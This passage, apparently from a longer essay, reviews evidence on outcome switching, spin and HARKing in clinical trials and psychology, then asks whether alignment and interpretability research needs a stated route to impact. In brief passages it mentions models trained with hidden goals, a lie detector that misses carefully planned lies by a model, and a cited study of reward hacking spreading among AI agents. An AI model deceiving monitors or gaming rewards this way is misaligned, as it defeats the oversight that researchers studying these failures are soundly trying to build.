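A clinical trial compares patients who get a treatment with similar patients who don't. Its primary outcome is the measurement researchers name in advance as the main test of the treatment, such as deaths within a year. Other measurements, such as blood pressure or days in hospital, are secondary outcomes. Outcome switching means reporting a study's results using measures other than those named in advance, without disclosing the change.

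Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. This protects readers well if there is only one test. Suppose instead that a treatment does nothing and the researchers measure 20 independent outcomes. The chance that at least one of them looks significant is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

About half of these false alarms would make the treatment look harmful. The chance of at least one that makes it look beneficial is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%, compared with 2.5% for a single outcome named in advance. As with the 19 routes to impact for interpretability, the remedy is to demand stronger evidence for each outcome, but a reader who sees only the successful one doesn't know to do this. The problem is smaller when outcomes overlap, as real ones usually do.

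### Comparing plans with publications

*Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared the plans of 102 trials, approved by two Danish ethics committees in 1994 and 1995, with the published articles. In 82 of the trials, a primary outcome was named in the plan, the article or both, and in 51 of those (62%) the two documents differed on it. The trials' researchers had demoted a planned primary outcome in 26 trials, left one out in 20, and in 11 reported one that the plan didn't mention. None of the articles mentioned that the plan had changed.

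Significant results were also more likely to be reported in enough detail for other researchers to use. The odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant measures of benefit as for non-significant ones (for example, 71% against 50%). For measures of harm, the odds were 4.7 times as high. All four studies that *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* compares on this point found a bias in the same direction.

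It is less clear that researchers switch primary outcomes to get better results. Among the 51 Danish trials, the changes favoured significant results in 16 and non-significant results in 14, and were mixed or unclear in the other 21. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* summarises an audit of surgical trials by Hannink and colleagues, which found discrepancies in 75 of 152 trials, but only 21 of the 75 favoured significant results. Some plans were probably vague. Researchers may also want a non-significant result, for instance to show that a drug has no more side effects than its rival. An unannounced change is therefore a reason to distrust the result, but fairly weak evidence of why the researchers made it.

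Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left out any outcomes. Of the 49 who replied, 42 wrongly said no. Some may have forgotten, since several years had passed. The auditors then sent lists of the missing outcomes, and 23 researchers gave reasons for leaving out measures of benefit. Seven mentioned that the results weren't significant, seven mentioned a lack of space, and seven mentioned a lack of clinical importance.

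### How journals answered correction letters

Many medical journals endorse CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. Under CONSORT, researchers can change an outcome after a trial starts, but they have to say so and explain why. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked whether five leading journals listed as CONSORT endorsers enforced this rule. The team examined all 67 trials that the journals published over six weeks in late 2015, spending one to seven hours on each. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the trial's researchers had declared the change.

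Even so, 58 of the 67 trials broke the guidelines. Authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying they were new. The team wrote to the journals about all 58.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
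| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The journals with the best figures for primary outcomes published none of the letters, although the figures for the *BMJ* and *Annals* come from very few trials. The *BMJ* and *Annals* put their letters online immediately, while *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print those it accepted. Many readers of the original article would never have seen a correction that late.

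The editors gave several reasons for resisting. The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT. Both it and *JAMA* said they had no room for every planned outcome, but the trial papers included several unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* added that any interested reader could compare the article with the plan. For most of the 67 trials, though, the public had no access to a plan written before the trial, so readers would have had to rely on the shorter entry in a public registry.

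The editors of *Annals* made the better point that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones. They had learned this from experience, and wrote that advance specification "is not an altar at which to worship". This is a good reason to let researchers change their plans, which CONSORT already does, but not to leave readers unaware of the change. The *BMJ* formally corrected one of the trials, and *Annals* corrected a statement about whether a trial's plan was available. *Annals* also began to require authors to submit their plans for publication, which it said it had already intended to do.

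Goldacre and colleagues were a party to this dispute, so their account of the journals' replies may not be neutral. But they posted their assessment of every outcome online, and after authors and editors examined these assessments, Goldacre's team accepted only two errors among 756 discrepancies. The team also added two outcomes to its own study after it had begun, and told readers so.

### Spin

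An author can report the planned outcome and still mislead readers through spin, which is wording that makes a result look more favourable than the data warrant. Spin is easiest to recognise in trials whose primary outcome showed no significant difference. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), by Isabelle Boutron and colleagues, examined 72 such trials, drawn from 616 reports published in December 2006. The abstract's conclusions contained spin in 42 of the 72 reports (58%) and discussed only the treatment's effectiveness in 17. Spin also appeared in the main text's conclusions in 36 reports and in the title in 13.

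Boutron's definition covers authors' misleading emphasis "whatever their motive", so these figures don't show how many meant to deceive. More recent audits have found similar or higher rates. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* found spin in 31 of 59 trials, and *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found it in 40 of 51 abstracts. The most common technique in the dental abstracts' results was to report that treated patients had improved since the start of the trial. Patients often improve without treatment, so trials need a comparison group to show whether the treatment helped.

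The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes a later experiment in which Boutron and colleagues tested whether spin affects readers' judgment. They gave 300 clinicians the abstract of a cancer trial with a non-significant primary outcome, and a random half got a version with spin. That half rated the treatment about 0.7 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10. All 300 had experience of writing up, running or reviewing trials, so expertise didn't fully protect them from spin.

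An auditor can compare the wording of a trial report with the trial's primary result. Promotional words in grant applications are harder to judge because the work they describe has no results yet.

### Hypotheses that come after the results

In social science, researchers often change the hypothesis as well as the measurement. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named this HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"), which means presenting a hypothesis formed after the results as if it came first. Suppose a psychologist expects music to help students memorise words. She finds no effect overall, but notices that music seemed to help the left-handed students. If she then writes that she had predicted a benefit for left-handed people, the data that gave her the idea will appear to have tested it.

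Kerr worried that presenting unexpected findings as predictions turns chance results into theories and hides the hypotheses that failed. He also pointed out that respected psychologists recommended something close to it. Daryl Bem's well-known guide to writing journal articles advised researchers to write the article that made the most sense once they had seen the results, rather than the one they had planned. The practice seems to be common. When Leslie John and colleagues (2012) surveyed about 2,000 American psychologists, 27% admitted to having reported an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it. The figure rose to 35% among those who had an incentive to answer honestly.

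Mark Rubin, another psychologist, argues that HARKing is harmless in some circumstances and harmful in others. In 2017 he distinguished inventing a hypothesis to fit the results, finding a suitable one in the earlier literature, and leaving out hypotheses that failed. If a hypothesis follows from an existing theory, readers can check the reasoning, and the quality of that reasoning doesn't depend on when the author thought of it. In a later article he reviewed the harms that Kerr had listed and concluded that nobody had yet shown that HARKing caused findings that other researchers couldn't repeat.

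The oddity in Mercury's orbit that Le Verrier blamed on Vulcan gives Rubin some support. Astronomers had known about it for more than 50 years when Einstein showed in 1915 that his new theory of gravity accounted for it. It was still strong evidence, because the theory had nothing he could adjust to get the right answer. Few theories in psychology are so rigid. If the same theory could have explained the opposite result just as well, a convincing derivation is only weak evidence that the hypothesis is true. Readers also can't tell how many other hypotheses the author tried. Theories about how research will influence regulators or students are even looser, so Rubin's defence gives little help to someone who thought of such a benefit late and presents it as the original plan.

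Critics of HARKing also disagree about how strict the rules should be. Berna Devezer and colleagues examined the popular claim that researchers must never use the same data twice and found it too sweeping. The post *the torture of straw men*, which includes their abstract, argues that they were attacking a cruder view than most reformers hold, as its title suggests. Devezer later co-wrote the critique that led to a prominent retraction, so a belief that researchers must always stick to their plans can't explain that critique.

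### The retraction of Protzko and colleagues

Social scientists have often failed to replicate findings, that is, to get the same result when they repeat a study with new participants. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 claims (55%) from papers published between 2009 and 2018 replicated.

In November 2023, John Protzko and 16 colleagues reported a much better result, a replication rate of 86%, in "High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable", published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Over six years, four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects, tested them on large samples, and tried to replicate them. According to the critics quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), the team credited this rate to rigorous practices, including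 large samples and preregistration, which is a dated public record of plans or predictions made before the results are known.

Some of the best-known advocates of these practices co-wrote the paper, including Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science. UC Santa Barbara announced the paper with a quotation calling it "an existence proof", and Nosek's organisation announced it in *the reforms are working*.

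In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Devezer wrote that the project had originally set out to study the decline effect, not replicability. The plan had been to test whether merely investigating a phenomenon scientifically could make its effect shrink when researchers studied it again. They also found that the researchers had not preregistered their analyses of replicability, although the project's paper said they had. An effect that doesn't shrink is easier to replicate, so the new framing may have seemed natural to the researchers, but readers would have interpreted the 86% differently if they had known that the project wasn't designed to measure it.

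Some of the critique's other objections would have applied even if replicability had been the planned outcome. All four laboratories used the rigorous practices, so there was no comparison group to show how well the effects would have replicated without them. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2023), in *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, highlighted another objection from the critique, that the study's measure of replicability differed from earlier ones in three ways. This makes it risky to compare 86% with figures like 55%.

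The journal investigated for more than seven months and asked Hullman to be a reviewer. She wasn't a neutral choice because she had already criticised the paper in public, as she says in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). Her main objection was about the pilot studies, the small early tests in which the laboratories looked for effects. She found that "original discoveries" sometimes meant effects in the pilots and sometimes effects in the larger tests that followed. The authors also said they had preregistered the pilots, but she could find only a handful of the preregistrations.

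The pilots affect how a high replication rate should be interpreted. If a laboratory pilots 100 ideas and continues with the 16 that look strongest, a high rate among the 16 may be due as much to the screening as to the care taken afterwards. To judge this, a reader would need to know how many ideas the laboratories dropped and why.

The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), cites "lack of transparency and misstatement of the hypotheses and predictions" that the study was meant to test. It also lists missing preregistration, measures and analyses chosen with knowledge of the data, and incomplete reporting.

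Comments under Hullman's post show that the authors contested at least some of the objections and planned to submit a new paper. A commenter who had worked on the critique said this was more than an embarrassing mistake, and that the authors had obscured the project's original purpose and moved some inconvenient results to the supplement. Another commenter, evidently the statistician Andrew Gelman, thought the retraction was defensible but that applying the same standard to everyone would require journals to retract vast numbers of papers. Hullman replied that she might once have agreed that it was unfair to single this paper out, but had changed her mind, partly because reviewers had told the authors about some of the main problems years before. A third commenter was uneasy that the journal had published the paper after receiving many of these objections.

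The record shows that the paper's stated purpose changed and that readers weren't told. It doesn't show what each of the 17 authors knew or believed, and those who contributed only data may never have compared the final text with the plan. The retraction removes one piece of evidence that rigorous practices work, but it doesn't show that they don't. When Spiegeloog, a student magazine in Amsterdam, looked at the project's online files in March 2024, it found a plan for analysing the replications but none for the claim about what had caused the high replication rate. The critics could make their case only because the authors had put so much of their material online.

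### Whether registration helped

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, while all of those published from 2000 onwards had. The share that found a significant benefit on the primary outcome fell from 17 of 30 (57%) in the earlier group to 2 of 25 (8%) in the later one.

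Of the 25 later trials, 12 had a significant positive result on some other heart-related outcome. If their researchers had been free to pick that outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 of the 25 (48% to 56%) could have reported a benefit. This is close to the earlier rate, and it is the best reason to think registration made a difference.

But Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the drop. Trials weren't registered at random, and other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute became more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out a shift towards comparing new drugs with effective older ones, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. Null results are also normal in very large trials. Only 33 of the 120 in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller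 Trials* significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

Psychology has a stricter form of registration called a Registered Report. Reviewers assess the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the result, if the researchers follow the plan. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

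This comparison isn't randomized either. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for risky ideas, or to repeat findings that they already doubt. The 96% is suspicious even without a comparison, though. Suppose that a share p of hypotheses are true, and that a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The share of positive results should then be

0.8p + 0.05(1 − p).

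The share of positive results can't exceed 80%, even if every hypothesis psychologists test is true. A share of 44% would mean about half of the hypotheses were true, which is much easier to believe. Something must therefore be filtering the ordinary literature, whether journals rejecting null results, researchers not submitting them, or researchers changing their hypotheses to fit the results (HARKing). Registered Reports make all three harder, so comparing them with ordinary papers can't show how much HARKing contributes.

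The evidence for ordinary preregistration, without early acceptance by a journal, is weaker. Thomas Schäfer and Marcus Schwarz (2019) found positive results in 64% of preregistered papers and 79% of others, a much smaller gap. *I've Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration*, by the psychologist Luke Conway (2026), cites a comparison of 193 preregistered studies with 193 matched ones, in which preregistration did not improve reporting. After advocates sent him other studies, Conway moved slightly in their favour, but he still thinks preregistration deserves only a small role.

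One reason for the weak results may be that many researchers don't follow their plans. Aline Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked 27 preregistered studies in *Psychological Science* and found only two with no deviations. Only one study disclosed all its deviations, and nine disclosed none. Olmo van den Akker and colleagues (2023) compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles and found that more than half left out a planned hypothesis and more than half added a new one. As in the Danish trials, the motive is unclear, because the added hypotheses were not noticeably more likely to have significant results.

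Even a reader who compares the plan with the paper can miss important choices. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that 67 teams tried to reproduce the results of 64 recent articles from that journal. They fully succeeded in 58% of cases when they started from the final dataset, but in only 28% when they started from the raw data. The teams struggled to work out which participants the original authors had excluded and how they had built their variables.

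Registration also does little if researchers don't do it properly. According to NEJM Clinician, an audit of 323 trials published in 2008 found that fewer than half were adequately registered, three years after most major journals made registration a condition of publication. Some were registered only after the trial had ended. A registry makes switching detectable, but someone still has to put in hours of checking, as Goldacre and colleagues did, and a journal has to be willing to publish what they find.

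### From trial outcomes to routes to impact

An alignment researcher who decides after her project ends what it was for has much the same freedom as a trialist who can choose among 20 outcomes. Readers see the benefit she chose and not the ones she hoped for and dropped. If she is like the Danish trialists, asking her about the dropped ones won't help much. If she openly says her aim has changed, readers can take that into account, as they can when a trialist declares a new outcome.

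False-positive rates are harder to calculate for alignment research. Researchers running a clinical trial know how often a useless treatment will pass a 5% test, because the trial has a comparison group and an agreed way of measuring the outcome, but nobody knows how often a useless alignment project will appear to have influenced a regulator. An auditor could therefore establish that an alignment researcher had changed her claim, but not how much the change raised the chance that the new claim was false.

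Researchers also measure a trial outcome within the study, on a date they set beforehand. If Hanna says that her work on arithmetic in a small model will improve testing standards, whether it does will depend for years on who runs the standards bodies, what they read and what their governments want. Her project could be excellent and still fail to improve standards because a sympathetic official changed jobs. She also has more good reasons to change her plan than someone running a six-month drug trial, so a change is weaker evidence against her.

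An unplanned benefit can be easier to confirm in Hanna's case than in a drug trial. If a trialist notices that a heart drug seems to help with migraines, this may be chance, and somebody has to test it on new patients. But if a standards body adopts Hanna's test, people can confirm the adoption without repeating her project. They still wouldn't know whether the body would have done the same without her, or whether the test makes AI any safer.

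Trialists who can't wait for the outcome they care about often measure an earlier step instead, which can badly mislead them. One of the trials on Kaplan and Irvin's list, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Such heartbeats predict death, and the drugs did suppress them. But in the part of the trial that doctors stopped early, patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. Hanna could similarly succeed at every step she can measure. Regulators could read her report, understand it and act on it, and still end up relying on a test that misses the dangerous models.

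## Whether good research needs a stated route to impact

The best objection to the charge of post hoc rationalization is that often nobody knows beforehand what basic research will be good for. Researchers running a drug trial can name their main outcome in advance because they know what the drug is for, but basic research aims to understand something rather than to produce a particular use. When nobody can foresee the value of the research, a funder who demands a route to impact is asking for something an honest researcher doesn't have, so she has to invent one or lose the grant. On this view, the demand causes the rationalization, and funders should stop making it.

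Hanna, for example, thought about regulators only because she had to explain on a form how her work reduced risk. Her experiments might still matter for a reason neither she nor the funder has thought of.

### A critique of almost every item on the list

Alignment researchers have argued about this mostly in the context of interpretability. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie (2023) went through Nanda's list item by item and rejected nearly all of it. He objected to several of the indirect items because there was a more direct way to get the same benefit. He argued that people who want AI companies to cooperate should work on governance, and that one public statement on AI risk had probably done more for coordination than interpretability ever would. This objection is close to Lewis's test of choosing as if the second purpose mattered.

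Segerie was just as critical of the direct routes to impact. Another researcher had proposed an eight-level scale of interpretability. Only the top two levels would help against a deceptive model, and Segerie thought the field had reached level two. He most liked an indirect route, outreach, because interpretability is an engaging way to introduce people to AI research. But he already had enough interpretability material for ten hours of classes and saw no need for more.

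Segerie also gave some evidence of why people choose interpretability. At the end of one training course in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were on the subject. Interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as other technical ones. He said that when he started in the field, he was looking for a way to reuse his background in maths and machine learning and didn't ask many questions. This suggests that many newcomers would have picked interpretability without the theories of impact, though it doesn't make those theories false.

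Ngo replied in the comments that this was the wrong way to reason about novel science. He argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. He thought alignment researchers spend too much time reasoning backwards from the outcome they want, and too little looking for questions they can quickly learn about through experiments. He did agree that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

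Segerie answered that this argument "proves too much". People can say that any unexplored subject has unforeseeable uses, so the argument can't show which one to explore, and he saw no alternative to examining the difficulties of each agenda. Ngo then proposed looking for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where researchers get rapid feedback from reality. He added that anyone who found this criterion too vague would have ruled out almost all great science.

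Ngo's criterion doesn't mention impact, but people can still argue about whether a project meets it. One commenter suggested that anyone who wants a principled understanding of deep learning should start from mathematical theories of it and use interpretability to find where they fail. Ngo doubted that those theories explain enough about the real world. The two could make progress on this by comparing the approaches' predictions, without first agreeing on how either approach would prevent a catastrophe.

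Shah, also replying to Segerie, said that he doesn't usually reason backwards from a theory of change to decide what to work on now, because it is very hard to predict what several more years of research will make possible. But he wanted to try interpretability on practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, because a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at them. Nanda likes to have several routes to impact in mind, but he largely sided with Ngo and Shah in his later review of *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*.

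### Newton, Darwin and Galileo

Ngo returned to the argument in December 2025, in a comment on Google DeepMind's announcement that its interpretability team had turned to pragmatic work. He wrote that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

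This fits *What just happened?*, where he also distrusts forecasts of distant impact. It suits him too, because his own theoretical research would do badly if funders insisted on such forecasts. The examples are all successes, but Newton also spent years on alchemy and couldn't have named a theory of change for that either.

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, responded to the DeepMind post at a conference workshop with *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), which tells Galileo's story at more length. In 1609 Galileo built a telescope from Venetian glass and showed the Senate that it could reveal ships hours before anyone could see them unaided. The senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, though in Bau's telling he had no practical reason to look there.

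A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and rewrote a paragraph to say more about the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. The correction matters here because a funder might ask for either an intended use or an important question. Galileo had no use in mind for what he might see, but he did have a question and could have explained why it was important.

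Galileo found a practical use for Jupiter's moons after he discovered them. The moons disappear into Jupiter's shadow at predictable times, so observers in different places can use them as a shared clock. He proposed to the Spanish crown that sailors use them to find their longitude. This never worked well on a moving ship, but surveyors later used the method on land to correct the map of France. The benefit was real, but Galileo could not have truthfully said that he first looked at Jupiter to help sailors.

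Unforeseen effects can also be bad. A commenter under the DeepMind post asked whether curiosity wasn't the main cause of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, and that the field put this aside when deep learning offered scores that were easier to measure. He admitted that it is easy to fit history to such a theory in hindsight. Segerie had pointed out in 2023 that insights from interpretability had already helped people design better model architectures. Researchers who can't foresee what a project will lead to can't assume that it will do more good than harm, which is a bigger problem in alignment than in astronomy.

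### Two studies that traced technology back to research

Stories about great scientists can't show how often undirected research proves useful. In the 1960s, two American studies tried to measure its contribution by tracing finished technologies back to the research they depended on.

Project Hindsight, a Department of Defense study, examined the research behind 20 weapons systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles. Its directors, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, reported the results in 1967. Their teams identified 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it. They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science, and attributed only two to science with no practical aim.

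The National Science Foundation funded the second study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES), which a research institute in Illinois carried out and published in 1968. The study traced five innovations and concluded that about 70% of the key events were research done without an application in mind, 20% were research with a practical mission, and 10% were development.

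| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Department of Defense, which funds research for its own needs | National Science Foundation, which mainly funds basic research |
| Starting point | 20 weapons systems | Five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope |
| How far back it looked | Mostly to 1945, about 20 years | 50 years or more |
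| Events identified | 710 | About 340 |
| Share from research with no practical aim | 0.3% | About 70% |

The different periods explain much of the gap. In TRACES, undirected research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and about 90% of it was complete ten years before. For a missile that entered service in 1960, Hindsight would have missed most research that old. Hindsight also counted only what made each weapon better than its predecessor. Newton's mechanics didn't count, because both the old missile and the new one relied on it. Sherwin and Isenson knew this, and wrote that undirected science had been immensely valuable over 50 years or more.

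TRACES had the opposite bias. It examined only a few innovations, which relied heavily on the previous century's science, and traced them back a long way. Anyone who traces a technology back far enough will find research done out of simple curiosity. Each study therefore reached the conclusion that suited the agency that funded it, and neither had to falsify anything to do so.

Later work in medicine had the same problem. In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps judged that 41% of the key articles behind ten advances in heart and lung medicine had no clinical aim when written. In 2003 Jonathan Grant and colleagues tried to reproduce their method and couldn't. Using another method on the care of newborn babies, they classed at most 21% of the research as basic.

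All these studies started with successes, so they are a poor guide to whether a new project will succeed. Imagine 9,000 undirected projects and 1,000 directed ones. If 70 of the undirected projects and 30 of the directed ones contribute to some later technology, a study like TRACES will correctly report that 70% of the contributions came from undirected research. But a directed project had a 3% chance of contributing, and an undirected one less than 0.8%. To learn which kind is more likely to contribute, a study would also have to count the projects that contributed nothing.

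The history supports the premise that people often can't foresee the uses of research, but it also suggests that the uses take decades to arrive. DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five, because it thinks powerful AI could come that soon. For people who share this view, a typical delay of 20 to 30 years between a discovery and its use is a strong argument against undirected work, though it is weaker for those who expect AI to shorten the delay.

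### Curiosity with a time limit

The DeepMind team doesn't require every project to begin with a theory of change. It lets people follow their curiosity under three rules:

- **Start somewhere promising.** The setting should resemble important aspects of future systems, as the study of models that reason at length does. The team holds work on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, so Hanna would need a better case than most.
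- **Set a time limit.** The team aims for two weeks and recommends coming up for air every few days to ask what the big idea is. Anyone who reaches the limit with nothing to show may extend it once.
- **End with a proxy task.** The researcher has to show that the insight makes something happen outside the vocabulary of interpretability, for example by correctly predicting how a change to the model will alter its behaviour.

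In one project that the team supervised, two researchers studying why models make things up stumbled on latents in a sparse autoencoder that seemed to respond to whether the model knew facts about a person or thing. To test this, they artificially strengthened those latents. They could make the model invent answers instead of saying it didn't know, or say it didn't know the answers to simple questions it could normally answer.

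The team allows researchers to choose the task after they have had the insight. Like choosing a clinical trial's outcome after seeing the data, this can mislead if someone tries ten tasks and reports only the one that worked. But a task chosen late can still fail as soon as the researcher tries it, while a claim about influencing regulators can't be shown wrong for years. Reporting every attempted task would remove much of the remaining risk.

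In a companion post, Google DeepMind adds that exploratory work needs at least one "somewhat plausible story" of how it helps. This rule alone excludes almost nothing, since even a worthless interpretability project would probably look plausible on at least one of Nanda's 19 routes, so most of the filtering depends on the proxy task.

Whether the time limit helps depends on how early good ideas show promise. Suppose that 20% of leads are good and that following one to the end takes six months. A researcher who follows every lead to the end will try two a year and find 0.4 good ones on average. If she instead checks each lead after two weeks and continues only if it looks promising, as 60% of good leads and 10% of bad ones do, she will spend about seven weeks on the average lead and find 0.9 good ones a year. But if only 15% of good leads look promising after two weeks, she will find about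 0.34 a year, fewer than without the limit. Under these assumptions, the limit helps only if more than about 18% of good leads look promising by then.

Ngo's examples are of slow work. Darwin published about 20 years after first sketching natural selection, though after two weeks he had more to show than most people. The DeepMind team accepts that a time limit may prevent some breakthroughs. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs, but they expect researchers to do too much of it because it is enjoyable.

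The DeepMind team also describes a group that works differently, Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic, which finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help before then. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal, until they found a pattern of activity that seemed to represent it. They had a task only after that, such as using the pattern to make a model harder to jailbreak. DeepMind attributes the difference to the group's early access to new models and unusually good taste in problems, and doesn't expect many readers to have either.

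### When the measure displaces understanding

Some critics think that proxy tasks will replace the understanding they are supposed to test. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (May 2026), yogesh compared interpretability to a game with two scoreboards, one for learning how a model works and one for improving a chosen measure. Looking inside a model takes extra effort, but pragmatic researchers compare the results with those of simpler methods that skip this step. He argued that, over time, only the lines of research that win this comparison will survive, whether or not they improved anyone's understanding.

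His main example is a method from Anthropic that trains a language model to describe another model's activations in words. Anthropic warned that the descriptions could include things the activations don't contain. This is a serious weakness, but it doesn't show that a measure displaced better research. He also overlooks that a proxy task can test understanding. In one such task, which DeepMind recommends, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it.

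*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a more precise objection, that success on a proxy task is informative only if the task picks out something that also matters elsewhere and rules out explanations that would work on the proxy but fail on the real goal. DeepMind itself gives an example of this failure, a lie detector that catches a model writing "I should lie now" but misses lies the model plans more carefully. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that supports the DeepMind team's change of direction, also warns that a task drifts away from its purpose as people get better at it. DeepMind's answer is to keep looking for ways the task could mislead and to replace it when it does, but that requires some of the understanding the task was meant to provide.

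So far there is little sign that pragmatic work has displaced everything else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, lists it as one of six major orientations in interpretability. It doesn't establish how people and money are divided among the six.

### Judging a proposal before the results

If funders stop asking for a route to impact, they need another way to choose between projects, and the obvious one is to trust experienced researchers' judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far such researchers agree, using their preferences within 92 pairs of proposals for empirical safety research. The researchers discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only labels in which they reported strong confidence. *TASTE* estimates that a human researcher would agree with these labels 77% of the time. Anthropic's model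 Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The human figure is well above chance, so researchers share some idea of what a good proposal looks like before the work is done. But 77% is the figure after discussion and with the less confident labels removed, and funders have to decide on doubtful cases too. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* also doubted that the judges had enough resources to reach a considered opinion.

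Baig and colleagues measured agreement with other researchers, not whether the research later proved useful. Researchers can agree and still be wrong. In early 2024, for example, many interpretability researchers would probably have preferred a proposal on sparse autoencoders to one on linear probes. *TastyBench* avoided relying on opinion by asking models to predict how quickly papers would collect citations. The models did badly, but the paper also suggests that citations may be a poor measure of good research.

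### "We cannot say yet"

A researcher who can't foresee the impact of her work has a good reason to leave the question of impact open, but not to invent a route. If nobody can foresee what Hanna's experiments will lead to, then Hanna can't foresee that they will inform testing standards. Anyone who defends a project by saying its impact can't be foreseen has to stop citing the specific benefits she claimed for it, or present them as guesses.

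Hanna could have written on her form that she didn't yet know how the work would reduce risk. She could have added that it is puzzling for a model to add numbers written as digits but not as words, that a particular change to the model should fix the failure if her explanation is right, and that she would stop if she had no explanation by a certain date. A funder can check the last two statements within months. Without a date, "we cannot say yet" would be another claim that no evidence could count against.

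This answer is honest, but it weakens her application because it gives the funder no reason to prefer her project to one with a credible route. She would be competing for whatever share of the budget the funder reserves for open-ended work. If the funder reserves nothing, applicants like her will keep inventing routes. Britain's research councils let applicants say they saw no route to impact, but inventing one was probably easier than justifying its absence.

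## Recording the intended route to impact before the work begins

Hanna first thought of regulators eight months into her project, when she had to explain on a grant form how her work would help. If she had written down her reasons on the first day, nobody would have to guess at them now. Before they start, researchers can register an experiment by writing down what they will test and how they will analyse the results. They can also register a route to impact by writing down who they expect to use the work, what those people will do differently, and by when.

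Some AI researchers already register experiments, though this is far from standard. Registering a route to impact is still mainly a proposal, apart from forecasts that a few grantmakers keep about their own grants.

A researcher can register what she will test and how without giving a route to impact, even if she has no idea who will use the result. She could do this for an experiment on how cheating arises and spreads in groups of AI agents, which Vaid (2026) studied in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*.

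### Registered experiments in AI research

Machine-learning researchers have tried psychology's Registered Reports, which reviewers accept before the results are in. According to *The pre-registration experiment*, the proposal for a NeurIPS workshop in December 2020, the field rewards people for beating the best previous score, and researchers leave out their failures, which other groups then waste time repeating. PMLR published the workshop's papers in July 2021 as *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues repeated the experiment in December 2021 with *The pre-registration workshop*.

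Journals have shown less interest. For a column in *AI Magazine*, Odd Erik Gundersen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology checked the 20 top-ranked AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none offered Registered Reports. Hardly anyone in the field had discussed the format, so Gundersen raised and answered objections himself. One was that most AI research is theoretical and leaves nothing to register, but an earlier survey of his had classed 81% of the research at top AI conferences as experimental.

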